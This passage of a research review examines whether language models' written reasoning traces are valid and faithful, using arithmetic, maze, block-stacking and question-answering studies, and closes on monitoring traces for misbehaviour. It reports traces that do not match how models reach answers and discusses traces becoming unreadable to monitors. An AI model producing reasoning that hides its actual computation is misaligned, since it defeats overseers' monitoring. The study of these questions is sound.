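3. the arithmetic is right modulo 23;
4. the trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Steps can come in any order, provided each follows the steps it depends on. Suppose a model writes m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. The result is still 16, because A and Q are both 21, but the checker rejects the step because A is the number of manatees, not glands. This rule is usually sensible, since unrelated quantities often have the same value by accident. Here, however, the problem states that Q equals A, so substituting one for the other is valid. The checker therefore rejects some sound derivations.

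It also accepts some unsound traces, because it ignores the operation that combines the inputs. If the model writes m = Q × w, it gets 378, which becomes 10, and then z = 21 × 10 = 210, which becomes 3. Every step uses the prescribed quantities and correct arithmetic, so the trace passes despite its wrong answer. In practice, 20 valid traces at 15 operations ended in a wrong answer, and in all of them the last step multiplied the right quantities in the wrong pairs.

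For similar problems, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used a checker that also compares the value of each quantity with the true value. It would detect that m should be 16, and would miss a wrong operation only if that operation happened to give the correct value.

### The claim that the models reason and plan

Ye and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, and others on a harder set with up to 21. They tested the networks on problems whose solution templates did not appear in training. A template is a solution with its numbers and names removed, and the 15-operation problems alone have at least 7 billion. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. Their 12-layer model still solved 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, and they concluded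 that it had learned to reason instead of memorising templates.

Ye and colleagues first inferred planning from the length of the models' solutions, which almost never included a quantity that the answer didn't need. This suggested that the models had identified the necessary quantities before they began. To test this, the researchers froze the network and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read facts from its internal activations. At the end of the question, before the first solution step, the probe predicted whether the answer needed a given quantity with at least 94.7% accuracy on the 15-operation set and its longer variants. Another probe predicted which quantities depended on which, even for pairs irrelevant to the question.

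A probe can show that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it, and the model's errors are better evidence of use. When a model computed an unnecessary quantity, the probe had correctly classified it as unnecessary in only 17% to 49% of cases, far below its usual accuracy. So a faulty step often followed a matching fault in the activations, and the probe could detect some of these faults before the model had written anything.

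Ye and colleagues also found that depth mattered more than size. A 20-layer network averaged 94.0% across their tests, compared with 68.6% for a 4-layer network with about twice as many parameters. In the deep network, the probe could identify necessary quantities from the early layers if they were close to the question, but needed later layers for more distant ones. This is consistent with the network working backwards from the question layer by layer.

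### Right answers after invalid traces

Because Ye and colleagues counted only fully correct solutions, their scores don't show how often a right answer follows a wrong step. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training for problems with up to 15 operations. Their models have 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and each trained for 100,000 steps on 512 newly generated problems per step, or about 51 million problems in total. They then tested 4,096 problems at each level:

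| Operations | Right answer, valid trace | Right answer, invalid trace | Wrong answer, valid trace | Wrong answer, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 20 | 29 |
| 20 | 3,154 | 256 | 132 | 554 |
| 23 | 1,626 | 750 | 109 | 1,611 |

Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of the right answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Puduppully and colleagues describe this as a growing gap between answers and traces. The model did not become more likely to give the right answer after an invalid trace as the number of operations rose. It was right in 41% of such cases at 15 operations (20 of only 49) and 32% at both 20 and 23. But invalid traces became much more common, rising from 1% of outputs at 15 operations to 58% at 23.

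The 750 right answers at 23 operations had the following faults behind them:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| the trace does not parse | 352 |
| a letter used out of order, redefined or wrongly referenced | 14 |
| a wrong quantity that gives the same value or result | 234 |
| a wrong value that a later step multiplies by zero | 119 |
| a wrong value that reaches the answer but makes no difference | 20 |
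| a wrong value that no later step uses | 4 |
| a quantity that the problem doesn't contain, or another mismatch | 7 |

The traces in the last five rows make up 51.2% of the total and would pass any check that did not compare them with the problem. One of them gets a total wrong, adds 5 to it, and then multiplies the difference between the two numbers by 9. That difference is 5 whatever the total is, so the answer is right. None of the 750 traces contained an arithmetic error, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

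Such coincidences are probably more common in iGSM than elsewhere. Many totals are 0 because the problem lists nothing under them, and multiplying by zero hides any mistake in the other factor. About 15% of the problems have the answer 0 for this reason. The 234 cases with the same value or result may also include sound substitutions, like A for Q, which the published counts do not separate from coincidences.

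The headline figure also depends on how good the model is. At 23 operations, only 39.7% of its outputs had both a right answer and a valid trace, and training for twice as long raised this only to 41.3%. Ye and colleagues' model, trained with the same recipe, reached 76.8%. The other 23.2% of its outputs lacked a right answer, a valid trace or both, so at most 23.2% of its right answers can have had invalid traces. If those outputs included right answers as often as the equivalent outputs did here, the share was about 8%, a quarter of the headline figure.

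Rewarding valid steps may reduce it further. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations, using a reward that combined the final answer with the share of correct steps. These models solved 4–5% more problems with 15 to 20 operations than models rewarded only for correct answers. But the score counts an answer only if the steps are also right, so part of the gain may come from better steps on problems where the final answer was already correct.

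### Swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on the same kind of problems with damaged traces. One model learned from traces that belonged to other problems. Others learned from traces with the tokens of the first sentences shuffled together into a single block. Another learned to give the answer without a trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

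| Operations | Correct traces | First 10% of sentences shuffled | First 30% shuffled | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 48.9 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
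| 23 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

On familiar problems, the model with swapped traces averages 81.7% and the model with no traces averages 87.6%. These averages are high mainly because nearly half of the problems have at most four operations, and every model except the most heavily shuffled ones solves almost all of those. Beyond 15 operations, the swapped-trace and no-trace models both score close to the 15% that a program would get by always answering 0.

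In two printed examples, one about the bones of fish and the other about lizards in an enclosure, the swapped model wrote the same three statements about canned peas and canned broth, with only the letters changed, and answered both problems correctly. The trace seems to have become a fixed formula that the model writes before answering. Longer traces didn't help either. When the researchers matched each problem with a foreign trace that had the same number of operations, accuracy at 15 operations was 19.2%.

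The checker also rejects all the shuffled traces, but the shuffled block still contains names and values from the right problem, and the steps after it are normal. Shuffling the first 10% of the sentences did not lower accuracy, even at 23 operations. Because the shuffling ends at a sentence boundary, it affected about 21% of the tokens. In one example the model took the correct values 13 and 22 from the shuffled block and derived the answer from them in readable steps. In another it took 5 where it needed 19, and the error carried through to the answer. The first sentences are also the easiest to do without, since a solution has to begin with quantities that depend on no others, such as the 18 ilea.

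The benefit shrinks as less of the trace is readable. With half of the sentences shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations was 42.9%, still above the model with no trace. With all of them shuffled, it was 4.8%, and on longer problems the models with at least 75% shuffled mostly failed to stop writing. These experiments show that a trace can be useful without being valid as a whole, but they give little reason to think that its meaning is irrelevant.

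### Are short solutions evidence of planning?

Ye and colleagues trained their model on solutions with no unnecessary steps, then took the absence of such steps in its output as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues instead trained a model on solutions that compute every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, it averaged 2.45 unnecessary steps per trace out of a possible 2.66. When a tenth of the training solutions had no unnecessary steps, about 74% of the model's traces had none.

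This shows that the model copies the style of its training data, but not that a model trained on minimal solutions finds the necessary quantities without planning. The longer solutions also had an unplanned benefit at 23 operations, where two models trained on them scored 68.7% and 67.0%, while three models trained on minimal solutions scored between 47.3% and 58.5%. The extra steps may have given the two models practice with longer traces, although they did worse than the other three at 15 operations.

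A more telling objection is that the training question is always about the last quantity in the graph, the one on which nothing else depends, so a model could work towards it without reading the question. To test this, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. They also generated "widened" problems with more irrelevant sentences. The table gives the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contained an unnecessary step, for problems generated with 20 operations.

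| Problems | Original question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Widened | 1.3% | 9.6% |

Irrelevant sentences alone made little difference, but the new questions did. Of the unnecessary quantities that models computed, 89% to 97% lay on the route to the old endpoint, although only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available were on that route. In the manatee problem, a model asked only for the salivary glands might go on to compute the organs, but would almost never compute the walruses.

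On the new questions, over 90% of the correctly answered problems still had no unnecessary step, so Puduppully and colleagues' conclusion that minimality fails there and reflects how iGSM poses questions is too strong. A model that always continued to the old endpoint would add unnecessary steps far more often. The model could, however, follow the old route and stop when it reaches the quantity in the question. Calculating how many unnecessary steps this subtler shortcut would produce would show how much of the model's selection of necessary steps remains to be explained.

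Ye and colleagues had already found extra steps on such questions, up to 0.44 per solution in their harder set, and attributed them to planning errors. The new experiment identifies the kind of error. The two accounts are compatible if the model plans but its plan is biased towards the endpoint it has always seen.

### Why arithmetic differs from mazes

In arithmetic, swapped traces did worse than both correct traces and no trace, but in the mazes of Valmeekam and colleagues they matched or beat both on most kinds of test. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer chains of dependent steps explain the difference, which has some theoretical support.

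A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent operations it can perform before it writes something down. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length modulo a prime without written steps. iGSM's modulus, 23, is prime. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a logical circuit with T components can, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). This works only if the steps store intermediate results, which filler cannot do, as *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) also argues.

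Finding a connection through a maze may need fewer rounds of dependent work than long arithmetic. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can decide whether two points in a network of n points are connected by repeating a block of layers log₂ n times, rounded up, with n³ blank tokens as extra working space. For the 900 cells of a 30×30 maze, that is 10 repetitions and 729 million blank tokens. Because the construction needs so many tokens and only decides whether a route exists, it cannot describe what the maze models do. It still makes it plausible that irrelevant tokens could help with mazes and fail with long arithmetic.

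These theorems concern problems of unlimited size and do not predict where a 12-layer network will fail, but depth also matters in practice. In a simplified, symbolic version of iGSM, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports 24.5% accuracy for a model with one layer and 73.2% for one with eight. Applying a single layer eight times also gave 73.2%, so the gain came from more rounds of processing, not more parameters. However, large pretrained models can also improve without added layers. *Reading Between the Dots* cites tests in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18% to 34%.

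Other differences between the two studies may matter as much as serial computation. The answer-only maze model could predict each cell from the one before, a shortcut that may have held it back. Arithmetic has no such shortcut because the answer is a single number. The arithmetic models also saw about 25 times as many examples, all newly generated, while the maze models reused a fixed set of 500,000. If foreign traces help mainly as practice, they would help most when problems are scarce.

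Correct traces were also easier to write in arithmetic than in the mazes. The model trained on correct traces hardly ever failed on familiar problems, so swapped traces could not help by giving it something easier to write, as they may have done in the mazes.

Two experiments would narrow this down. One would train the arithmetic models on a fixed set of 500,000 problems to test the effect of data. The other would run the swapped maze models on longer searches to test the effect of length, which Valmeekam and colleagues measured only for a model trained on correct traces.

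### What each side can claim about meaning

The arithmetic results are the best evidence so far that the meaning of a trace matters. At 20 operations, correct traces raised accuracy from 18.0% to 83.3%, while well-formed traces about the wrong problem gave no benefit. Partly shuffled traces helped in proportion to how much of the solution remained readable. Valmeekam and colleagues' finding that irrelevant traces work as well as correct ones therefore doesn't extend to tasks with long chains of dependent steps.

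Sceptics can still argue that a correct answer does not show that the trace before it is sound, even when the training data is perfect and the model has no incentive to conceal anything. On short problems, a trace can also be stock wording with no content, and a solution may be tidy only because of the training data.

Neither side has shown whether the valid traces are faithful. One printed example gives reason for doubt. The model wrote a product as f × q, although q was 13 at that point, and then substituted 0 for q. The number it needed was 0, but it belonged to a quantity the trace had never defined, so the model must have got the 0 from somewhere other than the letter it wrote. To find out how common this is, researchers could stop a model after "Q = 21" in the manatee problem, change the text to "Q = 20" and let it continue. A model that relies on its trace should then write m = 15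 and end with z = 16. If it still answers 14, it did not get the answer from the written steps.

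## Pretrained language models that write steps in a checkable format

The maze and arithmetic models were trained from scratch, and each step they wrote had one defined meaning. Only the defined meanings matter for checking, because a checker compares the trace with the problem, and its result doesn't depend on how the model got its weights. Training from scratch mainly helps researchers explain why the model writes what it does.

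### Qwen3-8B on the mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They turned each line of the A* record into an English sentence with fixed wording, which a program could still check. For example, "create 1 1 c2 c2" became a sentence that starts "Adding Node with coordinates (1,1) in the open list" and ends with the two costs. As before, they trained separate versions on correct traces, on swapped traces and on answers alone. The table gives the results as percentages.

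| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning: correct plans | Answers only: correct plans | Swapped traces: correct plans | Correct traces: correct plans | Correct traces: validity among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kruskal | 1.5 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| DFS | 1.3 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 14.5 | 61.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 | 33.7 |
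| Searchformer-style | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

With correct traces, Qwen3-8B solved every familiar maze and never wrote an invalid trace before a correct plan. The small model trained from scratch on 50,000 Wilson mazes solved about two thirds of new mazes of a familiar length. So pretraining doesn't prevent a model from writing in an exact format and may well help, although Qwen3-8B is also about twenty times larger than the small model.

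Valmeekam and colleagues suggest, based on what they call preliminary results, that their small-model findings can generalise to pretrained models. One finding that does generalise is that a correct plan doesn't guarantee a valid trace. On Drunkard's-walk mazes, two thirds of the correct plans followed an invalid trace.

Their more surprising finding, that swapped traces work as well as correct ones, does not carry over. Correct traces did better than swapped ones on all five kinds of maze. The DFS mazes are the most informative because they were unfamiliar to the model and left room for improvement. On these, the model solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with no trace. Since swapped traces didn't help, the correct ones helped because of the information they contained about the maze.

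Valmeekam and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved the model. But training on answers alone improved it as much or more on every kind of maze except the Searchformer-style ones, where both versions failed almost completely. The gains probably came from the answers in the training data.

Qwen's unknown pretraining data limits these conclusions. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen mazes during pretraining and only needed to learn the answer format, which would explain the 99.7% with answers alone. This objection applies less to the DFS comparison, since all three versions started from the same weights. However, Qwen had probably also seen descriptions of A* in textbooks and code, which could make correct traces easier for it to learn than for a model trained from scratch.

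On Drunkard's-walk mazes, training on correct traces gave worse results than training on answers alone. The Wilson mazes used for training have no loops, so the traces never show what A* does when it reaches a cell by a second route. A model that has to write out a search it hasn't fully learned may do worse than one that outputs only the plan.

### One block-stacking step in PDDL

Block stacking has rules as exact as those of a maze. In PDDL, the rule for putting one block on another looks like this:

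```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?top ?base)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?base))
  :effect (and (on ?top ?base) (clear ?top) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?top)) (not (clear ?base))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables. Effects marked "not" are facts the action deletes, and the other effects are facts it adds. A domain file contains one such rule for each kind of action, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal.

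To check "stack b c", the validator VAL substitutes b for `?top` and c for `?base`, tests the preconditions and logs every change to the state, such as "Deleting (holding b)" and "Adding (on b c)". If the next step is "stack a b", VAL stops because the hand is empty. It can also suggest a repair, which here is to make "holding a" true.

### PDDL-Instruct

Verma and colleagues used VAL to teach pretrained models to plan. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, appeared in September 2025 and has two training phases:

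1. The model learns from finished plans with an explanation of every action. Some plans are deliberately wrong, and the explanation identifies the error.
2. The model writes its own plans for new problems as a chain of states and actions. VAL checks them, and the results guide further training, for up to 15 rounds.

Each round of the second phase first trains the model on single steps and then on whole plans. For a single step, the main penalty is the number of facts on which the state s that the model wrote differs from the state s* that follows from the rules:

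d(s, s*) = |s ∖ s*| + |s* ∖ s|.

Suppose the model stacks b on c, but its new state still lists c as clear and omits that the hand is empty. One fact is wrong and one is missing, so the penalty is 2. The paper treats this count as having a gradient, which training needs, but doesn't explain how to get one from a number that changes only in whole steps.

Verma and colleagues tested 100 problems from each of three domains. Mystery Blocksworld is block stacking with meaningless names, and Logistics involves moving packages by truck and plane. The table shows the percentage of problems with a correct plan, with up to 15 rounds when the second phase was used.

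| Model and domain | Before training | Phase 1 only | Phase 2 only | Both, binary feedback | Both, detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 72 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3 8B, Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 17 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama-3 8B, Logistics | 11 | 23 | 45 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35 | 41 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 3 | 17 | 19 | 44 | 59 |
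| GPT-4, Logistics | 6 | 27 | 51 | 69 | 78 |

The two phases together did better than either alone in every row. The GPT-4 results are hard to assess because OpenAI has not released the model's weights and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers applied their penalties to it.

Detailed feedback also beat binary feedback in every row. According to the paper, binary feedback is only a verdict on whether an action is valid, but the example of a binary prompt also includes VAL's log of changed facts and the action that failed. The detailed version adds the suggested repair and an explanation of each step. The experiment therefore compares more explanation with less, and doesn't show how well a verdict alone would work.

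### VAL checks the actions, not the written states

VAL takes a domain, a problem and a list of actions, and computes every state itself, so it does not check the states that the model wrote. Verma and colleagues compared the written states with the computed ones during training, but scored only the plan in the final test.

The 94% on Blocksworld thus measures answer correctness. A model could wrongly write after step 2 that the hand still holds b, continue with the right actions and receive full credit. Trace validity would have been easy to measure, since the model also writes out all its states in the test and the researchers already had a way to compare them.

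Verma and colleagues claim that their method is robust against unfaithful reasoning because VAL validates each logical step. But even if VAL had checked every written state, this would show only that the steps were valid, not that the model used them to choose its plan.

VAL also ignores any free text around the actions. This may be how the illegal "correct sequence" mentioned in the first section ended up in a training example.

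### Finding the first illegal action by simulation

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, obtained checkable steps from existing models through the prompt alone, without fine-tuning. The prompt describes a set of small functions, such as one that lists the legal moves from a cell, but doesn't include their code. The model writes out the calls and results as if it had run the program.

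A simulator then executes the model's chosen actions from the initial state. If sᵢ is the state before action aᵢ, the first error is at

i* = min {i : aᵢ is not applicable in sᵢ}.

The simulator ignores everything after an illegal action, because that action has no defined next state. Kumar and Cohen then add the correct result for the failed call to the prompt. For example, if the model walks into a wall from cell (3,4), the new line gives north and south as the only legal moves from (3,4). They repeat this over a set of training problems, then leave the prompt unchanged during the test, so the model no longer needs the simulator.

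The next table shows results for DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model, on 100 problems per task, before and after corrections from 60 training problems. A legal plan contains no illegal actions but may not reach the goal.

| Task | Legal plans, before | Legal plans, after | Legal plans, best other method | Plans that reach the goal, before | Plans that reach the goal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 40% | 89% | 59% | 33% | 89% |
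| 10×10 maze | 20% | 40% | 7% | 16% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 21% | 63% | 25% | 17% | 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 19% | 46% | 36% | 13% | 20% |
| Block stacking | 50% | 68% | 51% | 48% | 66% |

The corrections mainly taught the model to avoid illegal moves. In Sokoban with one box, fewer than half of the legal plans reached the goal, since a push can be legal and still make the puzzle unsolvable.

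An exact simulator has a clear advantage over judges of prose. Yeadon and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about the first faulty step, whereas a simulator returns the same step every time. In another test on the 10×10 maze, 57% of Claude Haiku 4.5's plans were legal after exact corrections, compared with 36% when Kumar and Cohen replaced half of the corrections with random ones. Corrections written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the full map in view, were about as useful as the set that was half random, with 35% of plans legal.

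However, the simulator follows only the chosen actions. If the model wrongly lists north and east as the legal moves from (3,4) and then makes a legal move north, the simulator doesn't detect the error in the list. Like VAL, it can certify a plan whose written reasoning contains mistakes.

### Questions with two checkable steps

Planning is unusual in having complete rules for every step. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) made steps checkable for questions about a text by splitting each question into two steps with known answers. One of their examples lists Morus Hasratyan's employers, with dates, and asks where else Hasratyan worked while at Haigazian University.

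| Step | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Classify the question | the relation in time is "during" |
| Find the relevant fact | Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975 |
| Answer | History Museum of Armenia |

The first two results appear in the trace in fixed wording, and a program compares them with the dataset's labels. The researchers fine-tuned models with correct traces, with traces containing a wrong class and wrong facts, or without traces. The final answers in the training data were always correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three datasets: CoTemp (questions about overlapping events), MARCO (real Bing search queries), and bAbI (simple invented stories).

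| Dataset and model | No trace | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Llama 1B | 44.7 | 45.6 | 39.6 |
| CoTemp, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3 | 63.9 | 52.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama 8B | 82.9 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4 | 28.9 | 33.7 |
| MARCO, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4 | 20.3 | 26.3 |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5 | 86.2 | 94.4 |
| bAbI, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9 | 95.2 | 94.4 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't necessarily improve answers, and the table supports this, since in five of the seven rows the model did better with no trace than with correct ones. Finding one or two facts in a short text may take so few steps that the model doesn't need to write them down. Correctness may still matter, because correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four rows. One of those four is for the largest model, whose results the researchers describe as consistent with their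 main findings although the order is reversed.

The evidence about individual traces is less convincing. Even after training on correct traces, 71.5% of outputs on bAbI had a right answer with a wrong trace, and only 22.6% had both right. The scoring may partly explain why the link between traces and answers seems so weak. On MARCO, models trained to name wrong facts named the right ones more often (52.5% and 43.9%) than models trained on the right facts (40.6% and 21.4%), which is hard to believe if the scoring program can tell right facts from wrong ones.

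Another figure can't be correct as described. Bhambri and colleagues report that Llama 1B gave a wrong answer after a correct trace in up to 94.76% of MARCO samples. But the model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly, so at most 66.3% of its answers were wrong.

They also ran a statistical test of whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent, and took the result as proof that they are. Such a test can fail to find a connection, but it can't prove that none exists. They report it only for models trained on incorrect traces, whose answers we would expect to depend little on the traces they generate.

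### Corrupted solutions to school problems

GSM8K solutions are ordinary prose, but each calculation also appears in a form that a program can read. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, used this format to insert errors. In one problem, the six students with both brown eyes and black hair are half of the brown-eyed students, who make up two thirds of the class. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18. Changing the division to a multiplication gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, and the program carries the new number through to the end of the solution.

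The researchers varied four things:

- the kind of error (six kinds, such as a wrong operator or a missing step);
- its position, in the first or last calculation;
- whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong;
- the share of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%.

This makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 settings, plus one with clean data. In each setting, they fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and then trained it with GRPO on the original problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts gave the right answer.

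After fine-tuning alone, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% with fully corrupted data. After GRPO, it was about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst setting was only 1.8 points below clean data. Accuracy after fine-tuning was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after GRPO.

Bad reasoning only partly explains the fall to 13.8%. In two thirds of the corrupted settings, the final answers in the training data were also wrong, so the model learned to give wrong answers. Training on correct traces with wrong answers did the most damage, and training on wrong traces with correct answers did the least. GRPO should easily correct a model that has learned to calculate properly and then write the wrong number.

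Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution while reinforcement learning discovers the reasoning. Their best evidence that fine-tuning teaches form is a test with just eight training examples, each a three-line addition with a false sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on the clean solutions and 35.0% without any fine-tuning. Some of the gain over 35.0% may come from learning the layout, because the grader accepts an answer only after a particular marker. With true sums in the eight examples, the result was 60.9%. False sums are unlikely to teach better than true ones, so this gap suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

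The second half of the conclusion remains untested because the researchers scored only final answers. On the mazes, GRPO raised one model's accuracy while the share of its correct plans that had valid traces fell by almost half, so higher accuracy does not prove that the steps improved. A program could at least have checked the arithmetic in the traces before and after GRPO, since the calculations are already machine-readable.

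### What a fixed format costs

The most obvious drawback is a narrower range of tasks. Even on GSM8K, where solutions are short and regular, Misra and colleagues' program could not process 560 of the 7,473 solutions, mostly because they skipped or implied a step. Verma and colleagues left out actions that take time or whose effects depend on circumstances, although PDDL can express both. Kumar and Cohen needed a simulator or planner suited to each task, and they don't claim that their method extends to tasks where the state is ambiguous. Bhambri and colleagues write that for many problems in mathematics and programming, no single scheme of steps fits every case.

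A fixed format also limits what a model can write about tasks that fit the format. Suppose three blocks stand on a table and the goal is any tower of three. A person would note that the order doesn't matter and pick an order. A trace in PDDL can show the chosen moves, but it has no action for "the order doesn't matter". The format's designer can reject such remarks, which stops the model from writing down a useful thought, or allow them as free text, which the checker can't assess.

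This loss of freedom may reduce accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on DeepSeek-R1's long traces for the CoTemp questions. Of the four kinds of trace they compared, R1's produced the highest accuracy in every model except Qwen3-8B, while the fixed two-step traces produced the lowest. But in a study with 100 participants, people rated the fixed traces higher on questions about how easy they were to follow and how well they fitted the facts, giving them between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 to 3.5 for R1's. The accuracy comparison is not entirely fair to fixed formats, since R1's traces are much longer and contain the work of a far larger model. A fixed format with more steps might close part of the gap.

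Names still affect a pretrained model's performance, as Debnath and colleagues showed in their renaming experiment. Even after the full PDDL-Instruct training, Llama-3 solved 94% of the block problems with normal names and 64% with meaningless ones. In Debnath and colleagues' experiment, the additional failures were all malformed or illegal actions. A checker catches such errors, but a designer who wants the model to avoid them has to choose names that suggest the right rules.

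## Whether the results carry over to the prose of large models

Claims about whether the prose traces of large models are valid rely partly on results from models whose traces a program can check. Researchers disagree about how far those results carry over, and about whether a trace has to be valid to be useful.

### The case against calling traces "thinking"

The small maze models learned only from correct traces but still wrote invalid ones before correct plans. Commercial reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct answers, which do not guarantee that the steps are right. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that if perfect training data does not guarantee valid traces, there is little reason to expect them from such rewards. They conclude that trust in an answer should come from a check by the user, a third party or a program, rather than from how convincing the trace sounds.

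The paper's position is narrower than its title, which is a call to stop treating intermediate tokens as thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace may contain passages a person can interpret as reasoning, but they think this may be accidental, because models trained on human text also reproduce its patterns. They exempt tool calls, such as a request to a search engine, because another program has to process them. They also don't object to research on how traces help the model itself.

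One of their examples is the word "aha", which DeepSeek's researchers highlighted in R1's traces. In a person, it can mark a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such inner state, since each round of computation differs from the last only by one extra token in the input. But the activations computed from that input can still change abruptly. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found many large jumps between neighbouring steps in the probability that a model internally assigned to the right answer. Researchers could measure whether "aha" tends to coincide with such jumps.

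If traces are useful only to the model, developers have no reason to keep them readable. Kambhampati and colleagues would let models use any intermediate tokens that improve accuracy, even vectors that match no word. They add that making traces readable can reduce accuracy. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on curated English traces.

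### Do traces make people trust wrong answers?

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a user study from their own group, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, as correct or incorrect. They earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

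The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the arguments afterwards. The table gives results in percentages and the difference in percentage points.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accepted answers that were wrong |
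|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9 |

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They conclude that traces persuade people to accept right and wrong answers alike, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell them apart. Kambhampati and colleagues add that people who see a trace accept more wrong answers than people who see the answer alone.

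The table does not support these claims. People accepted wrong answers equally often with a trace and without one, and they accepted more right answers with a trace. The full trace helped as much as the two-sided arguments did, measured by the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than four percentage points. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, a difference between two conditions has a standard error of about seven points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

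Another result fits the worry about false trust better. Participants found 56.5% of the traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers that came with those traces, although the published percentages imply that only about 55% of those answers were right. This evidence is weakened by the fact that participants rated each trace after judging the answer, and people who had accepted an answer may have been more generous. But they also found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and V3 wrote those arguments without access to R1's computation. People evidently can't tell a report of how a model reached its answer from a plausible story written later.

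### Informative without being valid

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. It gives two reasons this could work. First, some tasks need more dependent steps than a transformer's fixed number of layers can perform, so the model has to write intermediate results down. Second, models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to.

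Monitoring also requires that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default, because models learn during pretraining to use words much as people do. They acknowledge that traces are incomplete and that heavier reinforcement learning or new architectures could make them unreadable. One development they warn about is the use of vectors, which Kambhampati and colleagues would allow.

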